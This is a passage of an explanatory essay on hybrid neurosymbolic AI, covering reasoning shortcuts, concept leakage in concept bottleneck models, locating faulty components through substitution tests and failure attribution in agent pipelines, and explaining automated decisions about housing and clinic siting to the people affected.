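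Learning from several programmes at once requires decisions about all of them, and the result depends on which programmes are used. The disabled-only programme fixes the meaning of "disabled", but the network can still be wrong about whether disabled people are also homeless. Adding a homeless-only programme would fix the meaning of both terms.

Training a second network to reconstruct the input from the concepts can keep the four situations distinct, because the reconstruction fails if the first network merges any of the situations. Marconato and colleagues report that this works for images of handwritten digits but is impractical for street scenes, where most of the picture has nothing to do with the concepts. Even where it works, the method doesn't rule out swaps, so six assignments remain.

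Separate networks could solve the housing office's problem, provided their records are really separate. If one network receives only medical records and the other only housing records, a person's homelessness cannot cause the first to output "disabled". But a hospital letter addressed to a hostel would be enough to let housing information into the medical network.

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in some of the training cases. A person would have to assess a sample of applicants for disability and homelessness, which costs money and intrudes on the applicants. A small sample may not be enough, because a flexible network can fit the labels for the combinations in the sample and still get the others wrong, as the 3 in the table shows. In the worst case, the office needs labels for every combination, and ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024. According to Marconato and colleagues,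 concept labels removed all shortcuts in several arithmetic and logic benchmarks but not in the driving benchmark.

A handful of labelled examples per concept can work as well as full labelling if the examples of each concept form a distinct cluster inside the network. Having a pretrained model write the labels can also reduce the work, but the model's mistakes then become part of what the concept means. Marra and colleagues note that the need for concept labels removes one of the advertised advantages of hybrids, that they could learn concepts from final answers alone.

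If the office can't afford to remove the shortcuts, it can look for them. One method trains five to ten networks to make correct decisions but to differ in the concepts they assign. Where they differ, the name is unreliable, and an assessor can label those cases first. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the networks may have learned the same wrong meaning. The office could also try to work out what a trained network's concepts mean and rename them. Renaming would fix two swapped names, but it can't separate two groups that the network has merged.

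### How hard it is to rule shortcuts out

For two concepts, a person can list the assignments by hand. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, study how the difficulty grows. Their results concern one-to-one assignments, in which each of the network's outputs corresponds to exactly one label and each label to one output. In the worst case:

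- deciding whether a set of rules leaves no shortcut is coNP-complete, which means that a shortcut is easy to verify once someone has found it, but no known method can always establish quickly that none exists;
- counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is at least as hard;
- finding the smallest set of additional constraints that would remove them all is NP-hard.

A quick test for shortcuts is to swap each pair of labels and check that every swap breaks the rules. Takemura and colleagues prove that a system without shortcuts always passes this test, but show that a system with shortcuts can pass it too. For example, three outputs might have the intended values 0, 1 and 2, with a rule that each is one more than the last, counting round from 2 to 0. Swapping any two labels breaks the rule, but shifting all three round by one does not, so the test misses this shortcut.

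These results describe the hardest cases, so they are less discouraging than they sound. Takemura and colleagues also provide a program that searches for every alternative assignment, and a repair procedure that fixes one label at a time and needs at most as many steps as there are alternatives. In one of their examples, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the only rules are that the first and fourth add up to 3 and so do the second and third. Eight assignments satisfy these rules, but learning the true values of two well-chosen outputs is enough to identify the right one. Separating k + 1 possible assignments with r possible labels requires learning the true values of at least log_r(k + 1) outputs. In unfavourable cases, it requires learning the value of every output on which the assignments disagree.

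A housing office with a short written rule could therefore run this check before training anything. The check would be much harder for a system with dozens of concepts and a complicated rule, which is also where people would find the trace hardest to follow.

### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models make direct supervision part of the design. A concept encoder g turns the input x into a set of concept values ĉ = g(x), and a label predictor f turns those values into the output ŷ = f(ĉ). Each training case contains the input, the true concepts c and the true output y. The label predictor is usually learned, so the model need not contain a written rule. An agency could use such a model to predict how long each household will need support, from concepts such as "disabled", "homeless" and "has young children".

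Developers train the two stages in one of three ways. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts and the predictor learns from the true concepts, so the predictor first receives the encoder's output when someone uses the system. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from the concept values the encoder produces, including its errors. In joint training, both learn at the same time by minimising a weighted sum of the output error and the concept error.

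The design also allows interventions. If the model predicts that a household has no young children but a caseworker knows it has two, the caseworker can replace the value and let the second stage recompute the output. A radiologist might do the same with "bone spurs" on an X-ray. If the model uses its concepts as an expert would, correcting more of them should make the outputs more accurate, so researchers also use interventions to test the model.

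Because its concepts are labelled, a concept bottleneck model is much less likely to confuse disability with homelessness, but its concept scores can still carry other information. The encoder usually outputs probabilities or longer lists of numbers rather than a plain yes or no. If it gives disabled people who are behind on their rent a score of 0.97 for "disabled" and other disabled people 0.91, a check that rounds the scores will find the concept perfectly accurate. The second stage can still use the difference between the scores to detect rent arrears.

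This is called leakage, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives its two standard definitions. Both use mutual information, I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Here, Cᵢ is a true concept, Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it, and Y is the true output.

- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The representation of one concept reveals more about another concept than the true concept does.
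- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The representation reveals more about the output than the true concept does.

The comparison with the true concept matters because concepts are often related. If disabled people are more likely to be homeless, even a perfectly accurate "disabled" value carries some information about homelessness, which does not count as leakage.

If the four situations in the housing rule are equally common, three quarters of applicants get priority, and the uncertainty about the decision is 0.81 bits. Learning that an applicant is disabled removes all of that uncertainty. Learning that an applicant is not disabled leaves 1 bit, because priority then depends on whether they are homeless, which is equally likely either way. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the true concept carries about 0.31 bits of information about the decision. A value called "disabled"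 that carries more than that is leaking. The shortcut that reports "disabled" for everyone who qualifies would carry the full 0.81 bits.

Real representations are continuous and can have many dimensions, so researchers can only estimate these quantities. Leakage can also bypass the named values completely in models that add unnamed values to the bottleneck, because the second stage can use those values without restriction.

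### Was there ever a bottleneck?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage in these models follows from their training objective, which requires each part of the representation to predict its concept but doesn't prevent that part from containing other information. A part could even contain the entire input and still satisfy the objective.

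To measure how much information the representation carries beyond the named concepts, the researchers left some known facts about the images out of the concept list. They then measured how far the representation reduced uncertainty about those facts, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. In one set of artificial images, where the task was to name an object's shape and the omitted fact was its horizontal position, an ordinary network removed 35% of the uncertainty and a concept bottleneck model removed 28%. On photographs of birds, both removed 3.8%. The models also kept information that was useless for the task. In a second set of artificial images, where the scene's orientation was irrelevant, the concept bottleneck model removed about 21% of the uncertainty about it, and the ordinary network removed 43%.

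Almudévar and colleagues then added a penalty for any content of a part that its concept could not predict. At its strongest setting, the penalty eliminated the leakage in both sets of simple images. It also cost accuracy, sometimes a great deal:

| Task | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck model | With the strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object shape, first image set | 100% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
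| Object shape, second image set | 100% | 100% | 30.1% |
| Everyday objects and animals | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Bird species | 77.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animal class | 91.6% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The researchers say this loss is not regrettable, because it shows that the predictions now depend less on information from outside the concepts. The first two rows partly support them. The concepts in those tests contained little information about an object's shape, so a model could not have scored nearly 100% by using only the concepts. The list of concepts would have been a false account of how such a model worked. But a model that gets three shapes in four wrong is not useful.

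Espinosa Zarlenga starts from that difficulty. Concept lists are almost always incomplete, so the input X contains information about the output Y that the listed concepts C do not. In the notation above, I(Y; X | C) is well above zero. For example, a model that must identify reptiles using only a concept list that omits scales will do badly. Developers rarely know every relevant concept in advance and can't afford to label them all. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that useful models need some leakage, and calls it benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the unnamed part of the representation to carry everything about the output that the concept list misses. Localisation requires whatever a concept contributes to the output to be in the part that an intervention changes.

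Espinosa Zarlenga encourages both conditions with an extra training term, which measures the model's output error when all its concepts are replaced with their true values. The main experiment used photographs of 200 bird species and only 22 concepts. It compared a model that had 500 additional unnamed values and was trained with the extra term to an independently trained model with little leakage. The two recognised the concepts almost equally well, but the leaky model identified the species correctly 73% of the time, compared with 48% for the other. The leaky model also gained more from interventions overall.

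Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two models used their concepts by listing, for each species, the five values with the largest weights in the second stage. On average the two models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as two separately trained copies of the non-leaky model (4.5). A leaky model trained without the extra term shared only 2.0 with the non-leaky model. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why people who regard the non-leaky model as interpretable should not also regard the leaky model trained with the extra term as interpretable.

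One answer is that many small weights can matter more than five large ones. The overlap shows that the named concepts play a similar role in the two models, but not how much the 500 unnamed values contribute. Most of the 25-point gain in accuracy presumably came from information outside the 22 concepts, and nobody can read that information from the concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but replies that a non-leaky model could only give the same partial explanation of worse predictions.

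That argument is good when accuracy is the main aim but weaker for decisions about people, because the unnamed values might carry an applicant's ethnicity or address. Espinosa Zarlenga considers worries about fairness and privacy legitimate, but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general. A housing office can't do that, because it has to give a refused applicant its actual reasons.

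How much the dispute matters depends on what the system predicts. If a written rule defines the decision, as in "priority if disabled or homeless", the concept list is complete by definition. The two true values determine the output, so leakage serves no legitimate purpose. The list is incomplete when the system predicts a fact about the world, such as how much a neighbourhood would benefit from a clinic. The designers then have to choose between accepting worse predictions and letting the system use some unnamed information. Almudévar and colleagues suggest a compromise for future work, putting all the remaining useful information into one separate part so that the named parts carry only what their names describe. The trace would then at least show how much of each decision came from the unnamed part.

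### Correcting one concept at a time

Espinosa Zarlenga's training term covers the case where someone has corrected every concept, but a caseworker with a hundred concepts on the screen will correct two or three. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, found that such partial corrections often make the output worse.

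Correcting a named value accurately can make a model's total wrong. Suppose a model scores a household's need as the sum of a named value, "health problems", and an unnamed adjustment. The true need is 8. The model underestimates health problems in older people and gives this household a 5, but in training it has learned to compensate with an adjustment of 3, so the total is right. A caseworker who knows that the 5 should be 8 corrects it. The adjustment is still 3, so the total becomes 11.

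Verghese and colleagues prove that a model can meet the conditions for benign leakage and still have a higher expected error when the true concept replaces the predicted one. For any tolerance, however small, and any amount of harm, they can construct a case in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency holds within the tolerance, and the replacement increases the expected error by more than that amount. The two conditions restrict where the information sits, but not how the second stage's output changes when someone alters part of that information.

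They then tested how often corrections do harm on the bird photographs. They drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts, trained three models on each list, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error, but in 91.2% of the orders the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. Verghese and colleagues added a second training term, which penalises any single correction that makes the output worse. This reduced the share of such orders to 51.4% and barely changed accuracy (78.2% before, 78.1% after).

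The 91.2% counts any order in which the average error rose at some point, however slightly, and most of the rises were small. The largest rise averaged 0.0054 on the scale of the training error with the first term alone, and 0.0004 with both. A typical correction to a bird's wing colour would therefore do little damage. But these figures are averages over many images, which can hide larger harm in individual cases, and a caseworker deals with individual cases. Harm was also more common when the concept list left out more of the relevant information, which is likely to be normal outside the laboratory.

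### Before relying on a name

These doubts about names apply to values that a network infers. The food-rescue system takes features such as travel time and weeks since the last donation from maps and records, so there is no need to check whether a network has given them another meaning.

For those, the builders should first compare the value with the judgement of people who assessed the concept independently. Overall accuracy is not enough, because if most disabled applicants in the sample are also homeless, a network that has learned only to detect homelessness will look good at detecting disability. The builders should therefore report separate error rates for people who are disabled but not homeless and people who are homeless but not disabled. The results may not hold in another population, where the mix of these cases may differ.

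The builders should also be able to say what fixed the component's meaning during training. If the rule is short, they can list or count the alternative assignments, as in the housing example. Otherwise they can point to concept labels that cover the relevant combinations, or to inputs that contain no information about the other concepts.

A score can match its name and still carry other information. The housing office could test whether the "disabled" score helps to predict rent arrears or ethnicity among people with the same true disability status. If it does, the score carries information beyond disability, and the office needs to find out whether the decision uses it. The office also needs to know how much of the decision depends on unnamed values. If staff will correct concepts by hand, the builders should test correcting one or two at a time, because good results after correcting every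 concept don't show that correcting only a few is safe.

The clinic council has a harder problem, because nobody can label a neighbourhood's "benefit" from a clinic that doesn't exist yet. The council could compare the model's past predictions with what happened where clinics opened. If it has no such cases, it trained the model on a substitute, such as visits to existing clinics. Supervising the model more closely would then only make it better at predicting the substitute, and the council should call the value "predicted visits". Residents of neighbourhood 3 could then object that they make few visits because the nearest clinic is too far away.

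## Locating the faulty component

Even if every name in the trace is accurate, a wrong prediction can lead the council to choose the wrong site. Premise 3 of the argument for structure is that someone can then find the part to repair. Guo and colleagues made the boldest version of this claim, that one can trace any error to a specific point of failure.

Under a substitution test, a component is at fault for a wrong decision if replacing its output with the correct one makes the decision correct. Let F(v₁, …, vₙ) be the decision, where vᵢ is the output of component i, and let vᵢ* be the output that component should have produced. Component i is at fault if F(v₁, …, vᵢ, …, vₙ) is wrong and F(v₁, …, vᵢ*, …, vₙ) is right. Any later component that uses vᵢ has to run again on the new value.

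### One wrong prediction, then two

Suppose the model for neighbourhood 1 predicted a benefit of 9 from site A when the true figure is 5, and the other eight predictions are right. Correcting the 9 lowers site A's sum from 18 to 14, below B's 16 and C's 15, so the additive rule now picks B. The council therefore knows that the model for neighbourhood 1 is at fault and needs retraining.

Under the least-misery rule, the same error is masked, meaning that it appears in the trace but doesn't change the decision. Site A's lowest score is the 1 from neighbourhood 3, and no prediction from neighbourhood 1's model can raise it, so the rule picks B with or without the correction. The error could matter if the council switched to the additive rule or used the model for another choice.

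Suppose neighbourhood 3's model is also wrong and gives site B a 9 when the true benefit is 5. The table shows the additive rule's output as someone corrects the two errors.

| Corrections | Site A | Site B | Site C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 20 | 15 | B (right) |
| Neighbourhood 1's score for A | 14 | 20 | 15 | B (right) |
| Neighbourhood 3's score for B | 18 | 16 | 15 | A (wrong) |
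| Both | 14 | 16 | 15 | B (right) |

The two errors cancel, so the decision is right and the test detects no fault. But correcting only the score for B leads to the wrong site.

The council is quite likely to make that correction. It built the clinic at B, so after a few years it can measure how the clinic affected neighbourhood 3, but nobody can observe what a clinic at A would have done for neighbourhood 1. An honest review would therefore lower the 9 for site B to a 5, redo the sum, and conclude that the clinic should have gone to A.

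Errors can also interact, so their effects on the decision don't divide neatly between components. If the models for neighbourhoods 1 and 2 each overrate site A by 1.5 points in the original predictions, B should win by 16 to 15, but correcting either score alone leaves A ahead by half a point. If each model instead overrates A by 3 points, correcting either score changes the choice to B, so the test identifies both models as the source of the same wrong decision.

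An explicit rule makes these patterns easy to find once someone has the correct values, though it doesn't prevent them. Nine predictions allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations of corrections, and a laptop can try them all. Because the rule is additive, there is also a shortcut that works for thousands of households. Site A originally led by two points, so no single error smaller than that can have decided the result.

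### The image-captioning study

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, ran the substitution test on a working system that captions photographs, with people supplying the correct values. The system has three trained components. A Visual Detector lists the words from a 1,000-word vocabulary that seem to apply to the image and scores each one. A Language Model turns those words into 500 likely sentences without access to the image. A Caption Reranker then compares the sentences with the image and picks one.

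Workers on a crowdsourcing site repaired each component's output by hand. For the Visual Detector, they added and removed objects and activities. For the Language Model, they removed sentences that made no sense or read badly, and for the Caption Reranker, they chose the best of the top ten captions. The researchers put the repaired output back, ran the rest of the system, and had workers judge the new captions for 1,000 images.

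| Output repaired by hand | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual Detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language Model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Caption Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The designers had assumed that improving the Visual Detector would help most, so they learned something new from the exercise, which cost $1,850. On average, the faults also look separable, because the three individual gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from repairing everything.

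Errors in single images were much harder to trace to one component. One caption read "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the photograph contained no blender. The Visual Detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the Language Model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the Caption Reranker had picked that sentence despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues conclude that nobody can separate the three components' contributions to this error.

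In another case, a correction made the caption worse. The photograph showed a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard, but the Visual Detector also listed a computer. The original caption described the bear as sitting on a computer. After workers corrected the list, the caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, because bears with glasses are rare in the sentences the Language Model had learned from. Nushi and colleagues call this a non-monotonic error, meaning that improving a component can make the system worse. It resembles the household-need score in the previous section, where an accurate correction disrupted an adjustment that had been compensating for the mistake.

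Some work on systems with several components, such as *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025), assumes that improving a module can only raise overall performance, which makes the analysis tractable. The teddy bear is a counterexample, and so is the clinic with two wrong predictions, where the models' outputs are just added together.

### Correct given what?

The Caption Reranker's large gain is partly due to its position. It acts last, so repairing its output means letting people choose the final caption, which also undoes the other two components' mistakes. If the test were applied this loosely, the council's additive rule would be at fault for every bad decision, because changing its output from "site A" to "site B" always repairs a wrong choice of A. The "correct output" must therefore mean the correct output for the input that the component actually received. The additive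 rule received sums of 18, 16 and 15 and picked the largest, so its output was correct.

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that learned components make faults hard to locate because no specification settles which output is correct for a given input. They contrast the captioning system with a program that calculates taxes, in which one part works out a person's income for tax purposes, another works out the deductions, and a third writes the return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the part that computes deductions is not at fault. In the captioning system, a list of words for a photograph can only be judged better or worse, and developers expect a detector to make some mistakes even when it works as well as they hoped.

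On this account, a clinic system combines a rule that has an exact specification, like a tax program, with benefit models that lack one, like a captioning system. This contrast slightly overstates the advantage of explicit rules. Kästner and colleagues write that fixing a bug in the tax program should never make the system less correct, though it may expose other bugs. But if the program overstates both income and deductions by 1,000, the tax bill is right until someone fixes just one of the two errors. Kästner and colleagues would point out that the other bug was already there, but the taxpayer still gets a wrong bill.

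### Pipelines of language-model agents

Most current research on locating faults concerns agents, which are language models that take actions and use tools over many steps. Several agents often share a task, each with a role such as planner, coder or verifier. In failure attribution, a model reads the log of a failed run and identifies the agent and the step responsible. Later work has followed the design of the 2025 Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failed runs, each with one decisive step marked by experts. Early methods found that step in 25.5% of the runs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other.

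*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that newer models do much better than earlier ones but still miss the faulty step about half the time or more. The short transcripts average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Agent, short | Step, short | Agent, long | Step, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
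| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The scores on long transcripts are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test used only 28 long transcripts. A gap of 3.6 points between two models would then be a difference of one transcript. The agent scores matter more to the clinic council than the step scores, because the council needs to know which model to retrain, not which of 29 messages went wrong.

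The models' internal activity may also contain information that their answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of seven small open models, and these usually found the marked step far more often than the models did when asked. On short transcripts, the classifier for one model with 7 billion parameters found the step 47.6% of the time, while the model itself found it at most 14.3% of the time. However, the classifiers learned from marked runs, so they may partly have learned where experts tend to put the mark.

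That possibility is serious because the marks are an unreliable standard. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently mark the faulty steps in 289 failed runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. The experts had different ideas of what a correct run would look like. For example, one might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept their starting with code. *ReCast* (2026) found that language models disagree too. It asked three of them to find the root cause of each of 1,496 failures, and they all gave the same answer for 766.

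Researchers define the fault differently. Zheng and colleagues define it as the earliest mistake that led to the failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define it as the point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later, the fault under the second definition is the verifier's, because it was supposed to catch the error and the run was still recoverable. Both definitions are sensible, but they give different steps for the same log.

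The faulty step can also be guessed from its position. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that always naming the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time in the collections they tested. This method did little better than chance on failures where they could confirm the decisive step by replaying the run.

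*Who&When Pro* avoids relying on expert judgement by injecting known errors. It replays a successful run exactly up to some point and then injects one error, a method that produced 12,326 failed runs with a known fault. But the injection can itself leave a trace in the logs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that the logs of one text-game agent show no further reasoning after the error is injected, so choosing the agent's final piece of reasoning locates the error in 99.7% of those runs. These failures are also easy cases by design because each has only one injected error, so they provide little evidence about errors that cancel or combine.

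### Running the substitution

In all these tests, a model makes a judgment from a log. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one where correcting a single action would have reversed the failure. This is nearly the substitution test, except that the paper's system estimates the result of the correction from the log instead of making the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that researchers cannot tell from a finished log whether something caused a failure or merely tends to accompany it. They want researchers to change the suspected cause and run the system again.

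*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) looks for the faulty step in failed runs by agents that handle refunds, recalls and stock losses in a simulated online shop. A second model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The researchers restore the shop to the moment before that step, insert the new action, and let the original agent continue. They do this five times. They also restart the agent five times with its original action and subtract that success rate from the rate with the new action, because a second try sometimes works without any change. When they chose steps at random and changed nothing, 27.7% of the restarted runs succeeded.

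The evaluation used 62 failures that the agents made consistently. Of the 13 models, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

In one run, the only error at the end was a missing or incomplete e-mail to a customer. Seven models replaced the e-mail, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund, and all five continuations failed, whereas three of five had succeeded with the original refund. A council could do similar damage if it retrained the wrong model because of a plausible diagnosis.

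How often a model agreed with the others about the faulty step was a poor predictor of how well it repaired failures. GPT-6 Astra had the highest agreement rate, choosing the same step as most other models on 87% of the failures, but ranked eighth at repairing them. This weakens the conclusion of In and colleagues that earlier benchmarks had underrated models. They based it on their finding that models' diagnoses match experts' fairly well once the scoring allows for several valid answers. The models may well be better than those benchmarks suggested, but matching experts doesn't show that acting on the diagnosis would help.

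Some failures contain no wrong output to replace. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failed customer-service runs and found only 66 (11.1%) with an action that put the goal out of reach. In the others, success was still possible, but the agent usually stopped or handed the customer to a human. The missing e-mail shows that adding an action can sometimes repair such a failure, so people may be able to fix more than 11.1% of the failed runs, but someone has to notice what is missing. An aid agency would have the same problem with a household that never entered its records, because the trace would contain no score to correct.

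### What readable interfaces make possible

An advocate of hybrid systems can accept all of this and reply that the substitution requires readable interfaces. The method of Nushi and colleagues requires that people can read each component's inputs and outputs. If an end-to-end network maps records directly to "site A", the council has nowhere to enter the corrected 5.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence for this reply. They collected 220 failed runs with complete records of what each component received and produced. Their best method for reading a log named the right step in 30% of cases with the full record and 17% with the outputs alone. It named the right component more often, in 66% of cases with the full record and 54% with the outputs alone. Letting the method rerun parts of the system raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. Who&When logs contain only outputs, and Chen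 and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its cases a developer could not reliably find the fault from the log.

Having named parts that pass readable values helps a good deal in locating a fault, but it helps much less in an agent pipeline than in the clinic system. The clinic system's rule receives nine numbers, and the same nine numbers always give the same site. Agents pass each other long texts, and changing one message changes the prompts and tool results that follow, as Xia and colleagues point out. A different final result may then come from the correction or from chance.

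Even restoring the earlier state exactly can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated task at 24 points, restored each one, and continued with a fixed procedure instead of a language model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. A developer who compared only the copies would have missed these differences. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and including it removed every difference.

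The poor scores for agents are therefore weak evidence about finding a fault in a short explicit rule, where a person can recompute everything. They are much more relevant to designs like Seck's, in which a language model carries out all nine steps. In a system that combines a rule with models, the test works well for finding a wrong prediction passed to the rule, but it can't trace the error inside the model. It can show that neighbourhood 1's model should have predicted a 5, but not which records or which part of its training led to the 9.

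The council also needs a source for the 5. If nobody knows the correct value, the council can instead look for outputs that can't all be right, which is a weaker check. *SETA* (2026) describes a method that alters a system's inputs, checks whether each component's output changes as it should, and counts the violations per component. For the clinic, a longer journey to site A shouldn't raise the predicted benefit of A, other things being equal. A model that breaks this rule is suspect even if the correct scores are unknown. However, a model that overrates every site by three points would pass, and *SETA* acknowledges that an incomplete set of checks will miss faults.

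### Components with no correct answer

The council's difficulty with the score of 5 is practical, because a clinic at site A would bring neighbourhood 1 some particular benefit, whether or not anyone can measure it. By contrast, no measurement would show that adding the scores was the right rule to choose, although anyone can check whether the program adds them correctly and would soon notice if it left out neighbourhood 3.

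If we apply the substitution test to the rule anyway, it may not identify the faulty component. In the case with a single error, the model for neighbourhood 1 predicted a 9 instead of a 5. If an engineer corrects the prediction, the choice changes to site B. The choice also changes to B if a resident of neighbourhood 3 leaves the 9 alone and replaces the additive rule with the least-misery rule. Both substitutions produce the right site, so the test doesn't show whether the fault was in the prediction or the rule, although the engineer can at least point to a false prediction.

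Both rules pick B once the prediction is correct, so there is no need to argue over the rules here. It makes sense to correct the facts first and then see whether the rules still disagree. If all nine original predictions are right, the additive rule picks A and the least-misery rule picks B. Calling A a mistake then assumes that the council should have used a different rule. The residents may have a good case for that, but debugging can't settle it because it is a question of fairness.

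Many components mix facts with values. A benefit score from 0 to 10 might combine hours of travel saved with illnesses treated, using weights that somebody chose. If a resident disputes the score of 9, records could show whether the hours are right, but not how many hours of travel one treated illness is worth. The designers could split the component into a model that predicts hours and illnesses and a published formula that converts them into points. The substitution test would then apply to the predictions, and residents could see the formula, which is the part open to argument.

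Splitting a system into components doesn't help locate a fault when a component stands in for someone's judgement. In the food-rescue study, the learned model predicted the shelter director's answers better than his own scoring rule did. Where the rule and an answer disagreed, either could be the mistake, depending on which was taken as the standard. The researchers could find out which he meant only by asking him, and he chose the rule to vote for him.

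## Explaining a decision to the people it affects

Engineers look for the faulty component so they can repair the system. Residents of neighbourhood 3 want to know why the clinic is going somewhere else, and whether they can do anything about it. Premise 4 of the argument for structure is that the residents can understand the trace.

### Four things called an explanation

People use the word "explanation" for at least four things, and a system can provide one without the others.

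A trace is the full record of a decision. For a thousand households scored on seven criteria, it would contain 7,000 numbers, not counting totals.

A faithful explanation matches the computation that produced the output, but it can be much shorter than the trace. For example, "Site A had the largest total" is faithful. "Site A is the best site for most neighbourhoods" sounds similar but is false, because only neighbourhood 1 scored A above both other sites.

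A model is simulatable if a person can work out its output by hand. Anyone who can add can simulate the additive rule once they have the nine scores, but the models that produced those scores may be far too complicated to simulate.

A reason is contestable if a person could dispute it with evidence or argument and might change the decision by doing so. "Our records put site B 40 minutes from your neighbourhood" is contestable, because a resident can bring a bus timetable. "The third model gave site B a 5" is faithful, but most residents cannot show that the score should have been an 8.

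A reason can also be contestable without being faithful to how the model reached its decision. A council officer might write a sensible explanation based on travel times even though the model ignored them. Residents could then prove the travel times wrong, have the council rerun the system with the right figures, and get the same decision.

### From the records to the score

The clinic's trace is exact from the nine predictions onwards, but it doesn't show how the models made those predictions. If a resident asks why the third model gave site B only a 5, the council has to explain how the model got from the records to that score.

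The simplest solution is to make the benefit model readable too. If it were a list of weights, like those in the food-rescue system, a resident could trace the decision from the timetable to the choice of site. The food-rescue system lost no accuracy by being readable, but a council can't assume the same of its own model.

If the model has to be a neural network, researchers can study it from outside. Marra and colleagues mention identifying the circuits that carry out the computation, or training a replacement model. A more common method is feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to the model's output. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues warn that such methods only approximate the model and sometimes disagree with one another. If an explanation combined an attribution with the clinic's trace, it would be exact about what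 happened after the model produced its score, but residents should know that its account of how the model reached that score is an estimate.

The council could also change a record and rerun the whole system. Suppose it replaces the 40-minute journey to site B with 20 minutes, and the third model's prediction rises from 5 to 8. Site B's total then rises from 16 to 19, which beats A's 18. The council can now tell residents that B would have won if the journey took 20 minutes. This explanation covers both the network and the rule, and it uses a fact that residents can check. It doesn't show that travel time was the only factor that mattered, since a change to the illness records might have had the same effect.

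*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) describes a system with such a boundary, which handles manufacturing faults at drug companies. A language model reads the report of a fault and classifies it as minor, major or critical, and a fixed rule requires the company to notify the regulator of critical faults. The log can prove that the company sent no notice because the classification was "major". The software can check that "major" is one of the three permitted answers, but not that it is correct. The paper lists explanations that cross this boundary among the open research problems.

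### How many hybrids are explainable?

Two surveys have tried to count how much of the research on hybrids delivers explainability, and both give low figures. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, graded 191 studies on whether people can read both the values that pass between the neural network and the symbolic part and the logic of the decision. They graded 74 low, 110 medium-low, 3 medium, 1 medium-high and 3 high. The three high-graded studies all use logical neural networks, in which each neuron corresponds to part of a logical formula.

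These grades are based on the systems' designs, not on tests with users, and the standard is strict. One method in the lowest category uses a network to output concepts such as colour and shape, then applies explicit rules to them. Zhang and Sheng graded it low because the network's weights don't show how it arrives at the concepts. The clinic system would probably do badly by that standard too, even though its trace contains answers to several questions that residents might ask. The survey is evidence that hybrids rarely explain their neural half, but it is weaker evidence that their traces are useless.

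*Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024* (Colelough and Regli, 2025) selected 167 peer-reviewed papers from 2020 to 2024, in most cases requiring public code. Explainability and trustworthiness were a topic in 28% of the papers, compared with 63% for learning and inference. These percentages measure what researchers worked on, so a paper could count towards the 28% without showing an explanation to anyone, and a paper outside it could still describe a system that is easy to explain.

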